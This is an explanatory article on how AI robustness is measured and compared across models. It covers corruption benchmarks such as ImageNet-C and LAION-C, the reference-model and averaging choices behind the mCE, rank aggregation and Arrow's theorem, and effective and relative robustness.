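# Judging an AI system's robustness by comparison with other models

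## What it means to judge robustness against other models

Robustness is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps up its performance, or its safeguards against misuse, when its inputs change, whether the change comes from nature, chance or an attacker. A robustness comparison is any judgement that one system is more or less robust than another. Developers make these comparisons when they release a new model, and buyers make them when choosing between products. Most comparisons rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 publications critical of AI benchmarks, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove from which surveyors measured heights.

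Definitions of robustness differ on whether a system that performs consistently badly counts as robust. A standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find this too abstract to test, because it leaves open which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. It also leaves open how good the performance was to begin with. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) states that a model with very poor results in both training and testing can still count as robust, since it is consistent. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, require the system to maintain "specified acceptable behaviour",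 which a consistently bad system does not do.

### Kinds of robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. The shift is natural when nobody has altered the inputs to test the system. For example, a train's camera system trained to spot obstacles in summer daylight will eventually have to spot them in snow and at dusk. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lighting and weather among the conditions that railway systems must handle.

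Testers create artificial corruption by using software to damage ordinary inputs, for example by blurring a photograph as if it had been taken from a moving car. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, including fog, snow and motion blur, at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Testers can repeat such damage exactly and apply it to any image. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that natural shifts are harder to define precisely because they mix unspecified changes of scene, object and light.

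A deliberate attack is a change designed to make the system fail, such as a spammer's misspelling of words to get past a mail filter. An attacker may calculate tiny pixel changes to make an image classifier fail, or look for a wording that gets around a chatbot's safeguards. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is a system's average accuracy over the kinds of damage that commonly occur, from robustness to attack, which is its lowest accuracy under any change within a small size limit. A system may do well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

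The remaining two kinds concern systems that take instructions in ordinary language. One is robustness to rewording. An assistant should do the same thing whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". This example comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The other is stability under repeated use. A customer who sends the identical request on Monday and Tuesday may get a refund one day and a refusal the other, because language models choose their words partly at random. The paper classes this as consistency, separate from robustness, though the two failures look much alike to the customer. It measures consistency by computing (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and then averaging over tasks. An agent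 that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

### Why a score needs something beside it

Suppose a classifier correctly names the objects in 70% of distorted photographs. Whether that is good depends on how hard the photographs are to classify, and we can't tell that from the percentage.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *LAION-C*. They tested vision models and 19 people on photographs under six unusual distortions. Each model and person chose one of 16 categories, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. A large model called ViT-H scored 69.8% on "Glitched" images, in which software shifts parts of the picture sideways and displaces the colours. It scored 88.2% on "Luminance Checkerboard" images, in which a grid of lighter and darker squares covers the picture.

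| Accuracy (%) | Glitched | Luminance Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 69.8 | 88.2 |
| Best model | 78.2 | 98.6 |
| Best person | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 71.0 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50, an older model | 20.8 | 23.4 |

A score of 70% is thus about average for a person on the first distortion. On the second, it would be higher than the score of every person tested in the laboratory, but almost 30 points below that of the best model. ViT-H ranks fourth on both distortions among the 18 models for which Li and colleagues give separate scores, but it scores slightly below the average person on one and nearly 25 points above the best person on the other.

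Li and colleagues also chose how difficult the test would be. They set the strongest level of each distortion at the point where either people or a mid-sized model did no better than guessing. If they had set a milder maximum, every score would have been higher, even though the models were the same.

### What a system can be compared with

The closest reference is the same system undisturbed. ViT-H got 99.8% of undistorted photographs right, so glitching lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide an agent's accuracy under disturbance by its accuracy without it, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Both measures show how much the disturbance reduced accuracy, but not whether another system would have lost less.

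Developers compare a system with its earlier version to find out whether it has improved. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. But a new version usually differs from the old one in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot show which change caused a gain. To measure the effect of a robustness intervention, meaning any step taken specifically to make a model more robust, such as training it on damaged images, researchers need the same model without that intervention. Taori and colleagues measure the accuracy of both models under distribution shift, subtract the accuracy of the model without the intervention from that of the model with it, and call the difference relative robustness.

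Leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark score, show whether a system is better than its current competitors. Those competitors change from month to month, so a rank is hard to compare with last year's. A standard baseline avoids that problem because it stays fixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and divided every other model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same kind of image damage. The division is meant to offset differences in difficulty, since fog, for example, hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Taori and colleagues used a group of 78 standard models as their baseline to separate robustness from general accuracy.

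Human performance can serve as a check on the test itself. If people do as well on a new set of images as on the old one, a fall in a model's score probably does not come from the images becoming unrecognisable. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a small experiment in which people's average accuracy did not drop on a newly built test set. Human performance can also help to decide whether a system is good enough, at least where people do the job now and their error rate is tolerable.

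A comparison with people depends heavily on which people are chosen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI system. Li and colleagues recruited university students, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to answer. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task and could use an AI coding assistant, so the human baseline partly reflects the assistant's abilities. Human baselines are rare in tests of agents, according to the same paper. Where they are missing, other models tend to serve as the reference instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for an explanation when a developer has no human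 baseline and allows the scores of previously released models in its place.

### Five choices behind every comparison

Anyone comparing systems has to choose the reference models, test items, test conditions, judge and averaging rule. Each choice can change the result, and Owotogbe and colleagues count such differences among the main reasons robustness results are hard to compare across studies.

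The reference models set the standard to beat. A developer that compares a new model only with its predecessor can truthfully report progress even if every rival improved more that year.

A model's robustness ranking can depend on which test images are used. Li and colleagues ranked 40 models on their own set of images and compared the result with the ranking on ImageNet-C. The rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 means identical order. Roughly one pair of models in six was therefore in the opposite order on the two benchmarks, even though both consist of distorted ImageNet photographs.

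The result of a comparison can change with the test conditions, which include the severity of a disturbance, the tools a system may use, and the number of attempts or the computing power an attacker gets. For example, one of the LAION-C distortions breaks the picture into short vertical strokes. The best model leads the best person by 58.2% to 55.3% when results are averaged over all five levels of severity, but people beat every model at the strongest level.

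The judge is whoever or whatever decides whether an output counts as a success or a failure. When a system classifies a photograph of a dog, its output can simply be checked against the photograph's label. But if a chatbot first refuses a dangerous request and then answers half of it, a strict judge records a breach and a lenient one does not, so changing the judge may reverse the ranking of two chatbots. How errors should be judged also depends on what the system is for. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that selects videos for children with a detector of shoplifters. For the filter, letting a harmful video through is far worse than blocking a harmless one, while a shop may accept false alarms from the detector in order to miss fewer thieves. If the judge weights both kinds of error equally, the ranking may not suit either use.

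The rule for combining many results into one score can change which model ranks higher. On LAION-C, a vision model called ViT-L averages 57.8% over the six distortions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averages 54.1% on a sample of the images. Both do worst when small patches of other pictures cover the photograph, where GPT-4o scores 36.5% and ViT-L scores 22.4%. GPT-4o would therefore rank higher if the models were compared by their lowest score instead of their average. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because including them would let an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% look excellent.

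### "More robust than" and "robust enough"

An invented example shows how much these two judgements can differ. A pharmacy wants a system that reads medicine labels from customers' photographs, including those taken in dim light, and requires at least 95% of readings to be correct. It tests three products. In good light, product A reads 54% of labels correctly, B 60% and C 72%. In dim light, A reads 52% correctly, B 47% and C 41%.

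Product A is the most robust of the three by any ordinary comparison, because it scores highest in dim light and loses only two points when the light fades. But it misreads nearly half of the labels, so the pharmacy cannot use it. Conversely, if three products read 99%, 98% and 97% of labels in dim light, the third would rank as the least robust but would still comfortably meet the pharmacy's requirement.

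The 95% separates the two judgements. Owotogbe and colleagues would call it an acceptance criterion, meaning a required level of performance fixed for a named system under named conditions. That level has to come from how the system will be used and cannot come from comparing products. Tamponi and colleagues note that the tolerable loss is smaller where errors carry greater risk, as in clinical decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting such minimum results before the test runs begin, which removes the temptation to set them at whatever level the favoured system reaches.

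Under European law, high-risk AI systems must be robust enough, but the law sets no number. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of robustness. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the provision for giving no metrics or thresholds, and leave technical standards to supply them for each field of use.

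Other parts of the European rules rely on comparison directly. Developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must in some cases publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that they are exempt for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". How demanding that condition is depends heavily on how safe the comparison model is.

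## The arithmetic: how the reference model and the averaging rule can decide the ranking

### Mean corruption error

The mean corruption error (mCE) sums up a model's results on ImageNet-C in one number, with AlexNet as the reference model. For each of the 15 kinds of damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates at the five levels of severity and divide the sum by AlexNet's:

CE(*c*) = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅ for the model) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

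Here *c* is the kind of damage, CE is the corruption error, and *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the shares of images that the model gets wrong at severities 1 to 5. The mCE is the unweighted average of the 15 corruption errors, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a lower score is better. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption errors range from 57 for brightness changes to 89 for glass blur, which means it makes 43% fewer errors than AlexNet on brightness changes but only 11% fewer on glass blur.

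Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the reference but write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error. Any fixed reference does give a usable score, but dividing by its error gives more weight to the kinds of damage it handles well. If AlexNet got 50% of foggy images wrong and 90% of noisy ones, one extra percentage point of error in fog would add 1.8 times as much to a model's mCE as one extra point in noise.

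A second version, the relative mCE, measures how much accuracy a model loses. It subtracts the error on undamaged images before dividing:

Relative CE(*c*) = (average error under damage − error on undamaged images, for the model) ÷ (the same difference for AlexNet)

The two versions can give opposite results for the same model. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of undamaged photographs wrong, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and it also has a better mCE. But its relative mCE is 105.0, which means that it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when photographs are damaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy. Some other networks improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on undamaged photographs (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4)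 and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

The relative version can reward a poor model. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong equally often with and without damage, so its relative mCE is about 0, which looks excellent. *RECAP* (2026) reports a milder case, in which an experimental classifier is tested on damaged images of handwritten digits. The classifier has the lowest relative mCE in the comparison, 34.1%, but makes more errors on clean images than standard networks do. Effective robustness also addresses this problem, by comparing a model with others of the same standard accuracy.

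Researchers were still using the mCE in 2026, though often with a different reference model. *RECAP* keeps AlexNet, while *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of damaged Tamil handwriting, divides by the errors of another network, VGG16-BN, and reports scores from 0.75 for the best of nine designs to 1.85 for the worst. Some papers use no reference model. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports plain average accuracy on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.

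The mCEs in two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same reference model on the same images. Two papers that both use AlexNet may still differ in their images. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so it specifies whose AlexNet figures it divides by.

### How a different reference can reverse the order

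*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses the network ResNet18 as its reference, points out that dividing by a shared reference does not change the order of models on any single kind of damage. But the division can change their order on the average over several kinds.

Computer engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s when comparing the speed of machines. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, leads to mistaken conclusions when applied to scores already divided by a reference. In one of their examples, computer X runs two programs in 20 and 40 units of time, and computer Y runs them in 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's times become 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's times become 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower instead.

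Each machine looks faster when it is the reference, and the opposite can never happen. If *r* stands for the ratios of one machine's times to the other's, each machine would look slower as the reference only if the average of *r* and the average of 1/*r* were both below 1. That is impossible because the product of the two averages is always at least 1. When a developer uses its own model as the reference, this effect can only help that model.

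Fleming and Wallace recommend the geometric mean instead, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the model's scores divided by that of the reference's scores. Changing the reference therefore rescales every model's result by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

The reversal can also occur when the reference is a third model. Suppose model A errs on 20% of noisy images and 60% of blurred ones, and model B errs on 40% and 36%. Each model's scores are its error rates divided by the reference's. If the reference errs on 80% of noisy images and 60% of blurred ones, A scores 0.25 and 1.00 and B scores 0.50 and 0.60, so B has the lower average. If the reference instead errs on 40% and 90%, A scores 0.50 and 0.67 and B scores 1.00 and 0.40, so A has the lower average.

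| Errors of the reference (noisy, blurred) | Arithmetic mean, A | Arithmetic mean, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60% | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.548 |
| 40%, 90% | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.577 | 0.632 |

Neither A nor B has changed. The first reference is somewhat better with blur, which suits B. The second is good with noise, so errors on noisy images count more than twice as much as errors on blurred ones, which suits A. The geometric mean favours A by the same ratio with either reference.

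### Why a stable order may still be the wrong one

The geometric mean's stability does not make it a good measure of harm. It ranks A ahead of B, but if each model processes 1,000 noisy and 1,000 blurred images, A makes 800 mistakes and B makes 760. B therefore does less harm if all mistakes are equally serious.

This is because equal proportional changes in error affect the geometric mean equally. Cutting the error on noisy images from 2% to 1% exactly offsets a rise in the error on blurred images from 30% to 60%. With 100 images of each kind, the model would make one fewer mistake on the noisy images and 30 more on the blurred ones. A model with no errors on one kind of damage gets a geometric mean of 0, however badly it does on the rest.

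Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, raised the same objection about computers. Smith judges a machine by the total time it needs for the user's work. The geometric mean isn't proportional to that time, so Smith calls it consistent but "consistently wrong". In the example from Fleming and Wallace, the first program makes up 60% of the work and the second 40%. Computer Y is then the slowest of three machines by weighted average time, at 38 units, but the fastest by geometric mean.

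Smith's remedy is to average first and divide by the reference afterwards, so that the reference has no effect on the order. A's average error is 40% and B's is 38%, and dividing both by the same number leaves B ahead. Two rules therefore do not depend on the reference, but they rank A and B in opposite orders on these figures. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much harm the errors do. The mCE applies Smith's remedy only in part, since it adds up the errors across the five levels of severity before dividing but averages across the 15 kinds of damage afterwards.

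### Average score, average rank and worst case

A tester who doesn't use a reference model still has to decide how to combine the results. With the invented error rates below, a different model comes first under each of three rules.

| Error rate (%) | Noise | Blur | Fog | Average error | Average rank | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 | **1.67** | 70 |
| Model Q | 15 | 15 | 45 | **25** | 2.00 | 45 |
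| Model R | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 2.33 | **35** |

P has the best average rank because it comes first on two of the three tests, and the size of its failure in fog doesn't affect its rank. Q has the lowest average error, because that measure includes the size of P's failure. If fog could cause an accident, the user may well prefer R, even though it is the weakest model on two of the three tests.

Rankings by average loss and by worst-case loss also disagree in real results. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how well nine models answered questions about pictures under 133 kinds and degrees of image damage. On one of the two question sets, Molmo2-8B lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on average, the third-smallest loss, but its largest loss under any one change was 33.9 points, the worst of the nine. InternVL3.5-4B had the largest average loss, about 3.5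 points, but ranked in the middle on worst-case loss. A buyer who could keep the most harmful changes out of the system, for example by controlling how software resizes the pictures, would have reason to look at the average, but other buyers would need to know the worst-case loss.

Ranking models by their worst case also has a drawback, because a single test decides the result. A model's worst score can fall just because the tester added one harsh test, and the score doesn't cover failures that nobody tested for. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures for each model. It tests models that forecast quantities such as air pollution from sensor readings, under eight simulated faults such as a stuck sensor or missing data. The figures are the error with working sensors, the error under the most harmful fault,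 and the amount by which faults worsen the forecast. Models can rank differently on the first two figures, so someone who chooses a model by its ordinary error could pick one that fails badly when a sensor breaks.

Average rank is harder to cheat than average score. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it at the top. They used the records of 4,507 language models on 24 tests. The typical model needed 13 of the tests when the ranking used average score, and 22 when it used win rate, meaning how often a model beats another on a test. Win rate gives the same order as average rank if there are no ties. Not every rule based on ranks is harder to cheat than average score. With a majority vote between each pair of models, 12 tests were enough.

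### What happens when the tests disagree

When models are compared by rank, two of them can change places because of a third. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tests. Four tests put the models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tests in the order 2, 3, 1, and two tests in the order 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place, with ten wins each over other models. If a fourth model is added that loses to model 2 on all nine tests but to model 1 on only six, model 2 takes the lead, although every test still puts the first three models in the same order as before.

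Zhang and Hardt prove that rules based on ranks cannot avoid every problem of this sort. Their proof adapts a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- No single test dictates the ranking.
- A model that beats another on every test ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test.
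- The rule works for every possible combination of test results, with at least three tests and three models.

Ranking by win rate meets the first two conditions and fails the third.

The theorem inspired the trade-off between diverse tests and stable rankings in the paper's title but does not prove it; the evidence is experimental. Zhang and Hardt measured diversity by how much a benchmark's tests disagree about the order of the models. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they searched for the most disruptive way to replace correct answers with random ones. Random answers shrink the gaps between models on a test without favouring any model, so they reduce that test's influence on the average. The more diverse the tests were, the more the ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. In OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six rather different tests, the replacements reversed the order of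 54% of all pairs of models.

That figure is an extreme case, because the search could randomise 99% or more of a test's answers, which almost removes the test. When at least half the answers had to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs in OpenLLM fell to 13%.

Zhang and Hardt took eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, added weaker models to each, and tracked the order of the top fifth. One of these benchmarks was the robustness part of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. In more than half of the benchmarks, a well-chosen set of additions moved at least one leading model by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61, perhaps partly because some scores were missing and had to be estimated. The additions were again the most disruptive that the search could find, so new releases would usually change the ranking less.

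A benchmark that repeats one test many times is perfectly stable but reveals little about robustness in general. Robustness testers usually want to test different kinds of damage, so they should expect some instability.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that the theorem's last condition is too strong, since real test results follow patterns and do not come in every possible combination. For example, stable rankings are possible if the models can be put in one order such that each measure's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it. A majority vote between each pair of models then produces a ranking without contradictions. This ordering condition held for all 57 subjects of an exam for language models in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or about 41%.

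The same paper shows that failures are common in the remaining cases. It ranked 15 models on a history exam by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of answer. When it added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Adding one model caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Testers can check the condition on their own results before publishing a ranking, which is more useful to them than knowing that no perfect rule exists.

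### Leaving some models unranked

Another response is to rank two models only where the evidence clearly favours one of them. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs are left unranked. The strictest version puts one model above another only if it is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. The models that no other model beats by this rule make up the Pareto front. A and B from the earlier example would both be on it, since A is better with noise and B is better with blur.

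The Pareto front is little help when it includes nearly every model, as it often does. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that excludes more models, based on generalised stochastic dominance (GSD). One model dominates another if its expected value to the user is at least as high under every reasonable way of valuing the results, and higher under at least one. A way of valuing results is reasonable here if it respects their order and, for measures such as accuracy, the size of the differences. The GSD-front consists of the models that no other model dominates.

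Jansen and colleagues illustrate the gain with two classifiers on four data sets. The first has accuracies of 75%, 85%, 91% and 96%, and the second has 99%, 91%, 85% and 75% on the same data sets, in the same order. Each is more accurate than the other on two data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. But if the data sets are only a sample of the problems a user might face, it does not matter which accuracy belongs to which data set. The two lists are then identical except that the second contains 99% where the first contains 96%. The training speeds match up in the same way. The second classifier therefore dominates the first, and only the second is on the GSD-front.

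This step is harder to justify when each test stands for a particular danger. For a user who cares mainly about fog, a good result in noise doesn't make up for a poor one in fog.

Jansen and colleagues also compared seven standard classification methods on 80 data sets, by accuracy and the time needed for training and use. All seven were on the Pareto front, and three were on the GSD-front. A simple decision tree dominated four other methods, and in the remaining 17 of the 21 pairs, neither method dominated the other. The paper treats robustness similarly, with a classifier's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under two kinds of disturbance as three separate measures. This avoids having to decide how many points of ordinary accuracy a point of robustness is worth.

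### The case for a single score

A hospital or a bank that needs one system has to choose even if the comparison leaves three products unranked. It might choose by price or by a test the salesperson mentioned, and its choice will imply a weighting that nobody has written down. Composite scores, such as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, make it easier to choose. Smith accepted that people would use single numbers despite the criticism, and argued that a single number can predict performance very accurately if the user knows which programs the machine will run and how often.

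Jansen and colleagues object that a choice based on a weighted sum depends heavily on the weights, and becomes dubious if nobody can fully justify them. This objection is strong for a public leaderboard, whose readers have different uses in mind, but weaker for a buyer who knows how the system will be used. A combined score also has weights even if nobody deliberately chooses them. A plain average weights every test equally, including three that measure nearly the same thing, while the mCE takes its weights from the mistakes of a 2012 network.

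Other people can check an explicit weighting if the separate results are also published. To choose between A and B, the buyer needs to know what share of the incoming images will be noisy rather than blurred. A makes fewer mistakes if more than 6 in 11 (about 55%) are noisy, and B makes fewer if the share is lower. A colleague who thinks the buyer has misjudged the share, or that a mistake on a blurred image is twice as serious, can redo the calculation.

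## Large model testbeds: separating robustness from general accuracy

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why accuracy under distribution shift is not enough to rank models by robustness. Suppose one image classifier labels 80% of ordinary test photographs correctly and 75% of photographs from a new source, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with only 5 for the first model.

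Counting lost points can flatter an inaccurate model, as the relative mCE does. A tester therefore needs to know how much accuracy a model at 80% or at 90% ordinarily loses. Effective robustness, written ρ, is the difference between a model's actual accuracy under shift and the accuracy that its standard accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

Here *f* is the model, acc₁ is its standard accuracy and acc₂ is its accuracy under shift. β is the baseline, a curve that gives the usual accuracy under shift for each level of standard accuracy. In the example, the first model has the higher ρ as long as the baseline rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%, as it normally does. But somebody who only needs to classify photographs from the new source would still do better with the second model, which gets slightly more of them right.

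Relative robustness, written τ, compares the same model with an intervention (*f*′) and without it (*f*):

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

### Fitting the baseline

To find β for a given shift, Taori and colleagues began with their 78 standard models, which had no robustness intervention and no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set. They measured both accuracies of each model and converted them to logits. The logit of an accuracy *x* is ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)), the logarithm of the odds that the model is right. Then they fitted a straight line to the 78 points:

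logit(β(*x*)) = *w* × logit(*x*) + *b*

Each shift has its own line, whose slope *w* and constant *b* come from the fit. Converting the line's value back from a logit gives the expected accuracy.

Converting accuracy to the logit scale accounts for gains being harder to make near the top. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The second rise is almost four times as large on the logit scale. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best straight-line fits.

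Suppose a shift halves the odds of being right for every standard model, so that *w* is 1 and *b* is −ln 2. A model with a standard accuracy of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so the baseline predicts 66.7%. At 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and the baseline predicts 81.8%. The first classifier in the opening example then has a ρ of +8.3 points, and the second has a ρ of −5.8 points.

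With the same baseline, three invented interventions on a model with a standard accuracy of 75% might turn out like this:

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Under shift | Predicted by β | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75 | 60 | 60 | 0 | – |
| Intervention A | 60 | 50 | 42.9 | +7.1 | −10 |
| Intervention B | 80 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | +6.7 |
| Intervention C | 75 | 64 | 60 | +4 | +4 |

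Intervention A has the highest ρ, but it lowered accuracy under shift by 10 points. Intervention B helped, but any other way of raising standard accuracy to 80% would have helped as much. Only C raised accuracy under shift beyond what the model's standard accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for both values to be positive. Few of the models they tested met that condition, and none had large values of both.

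### What 204 image classifiers showed

The testbed covers 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, with about a billion predictions. Besides the standard models, the paper lists 86 models with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data, which leaves ten of the 204 without a category. The conditions include seven natural shifts and dozens of kinds of artificial image damage and adversarial attack.

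On natural shifts that came from collecting new images, a model's standard accuracy predicted its accuracy under shift very well. The measure of fit, r², is 1 when a line relating the two accuracies accounts for all the differences between models. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.95 for both ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and one set of video stills. It was 0.83 for another set of stills, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. Years of new network designs had thus improved accuracy under shift only about as much as their gains in standard accuracy predicted.

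Most interventions did not lift models above the trend line either. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were some trained on extra data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. More data did not always help, since a network trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection had a ρ of −0.23. When Taori and colleagues retrained models on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet images, or on fewer categories, accuracy fell but ρ did not change. This suggests that the variety of the extra data matters more than the amount, although the experiment did not test datasets larger than ImageNet.

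Robustness to artificial damage was a poor predictor of ρ on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-50 trained with two methods that distort the training images averaged 58.3% accuracy on damaged photographs, compared with 41.6% for the plain version, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 was −0.08. Across all the models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to damage and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks.

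The link was much stronger for a different kind of natural shift. In the video-consistency tests, a model classifies a frame and its close neighbours, and only its worst answer counts. Neighbouring frames differ very little, rather like a photograph before and after an attacker slightly changes its pixels. On one of these tests, effective robustness to attacks correlated at 0.84 with effective robustness to the changes between frames. A developer who tests only with artificial changes may therefore learn almost nothing about a model's robustness to some natural shifts, even if the tests are informative about others.

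The same test shows why τ is necessary. Models trained to withstand attacks had an average ρ of +6.7 points, which would look like a success if only effective robustness were reported. But the average τ was −8.5 points for those based on ResNet-50. Training against attacks had lowered their accuracy so much that the plain network still did better on the worst frames. On the second video test, the average ρ was +4.9 and the average τ was −0.7.

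The interventions worked better on some shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the pair of distortion methods that did nothing for ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2 gave a ρ of 11.2 points. One attack-trained model reached a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7.

For some shifts, a single straight line does not fit the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under the shift. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and models less accurate than ResNet-50 do hardly better than chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of standard accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit one line to the models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to those above it. A single line would have given every model near that accuracy a misleading ρ.

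### When the models learned from different data

These findings cover image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, nearly all trained on ImageNet. Models like OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, learn from pictures and captions collected on the web and can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet. Several research groups reported that such models had far higher effective robustness than any model in the earlier testbed.

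Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that much of this gain comes from the choice of standard test. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line, and so looked more robust, when the standard test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models lay above the YFCC models' line when the standard test was made from YFCC.

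A model tends to do worse on a standard test that does not match its training data. Its standard accuracy then understates its general ability, so the baseline predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted test and the model appears more robust than it is. This favours whichever group of models was not trained on data like the standard test.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict accuracy under shift from two standard accuracies at once:

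logit(β(*x*, *y*)) = *w*₁ × logit(*x*) + *w*₂ × logit(*y*) + *b*

Here *x* is accuracy on ImageNet and *y* is accuracy on a test set made from the other training collection, so the baseline is now a plane instead of a line. For 107 models trained on ImageNet, the web collection LAION or mixtures of the two, using the plane raised r² on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982 and reduced the typical prediction error from 9.2 points to 1.3.

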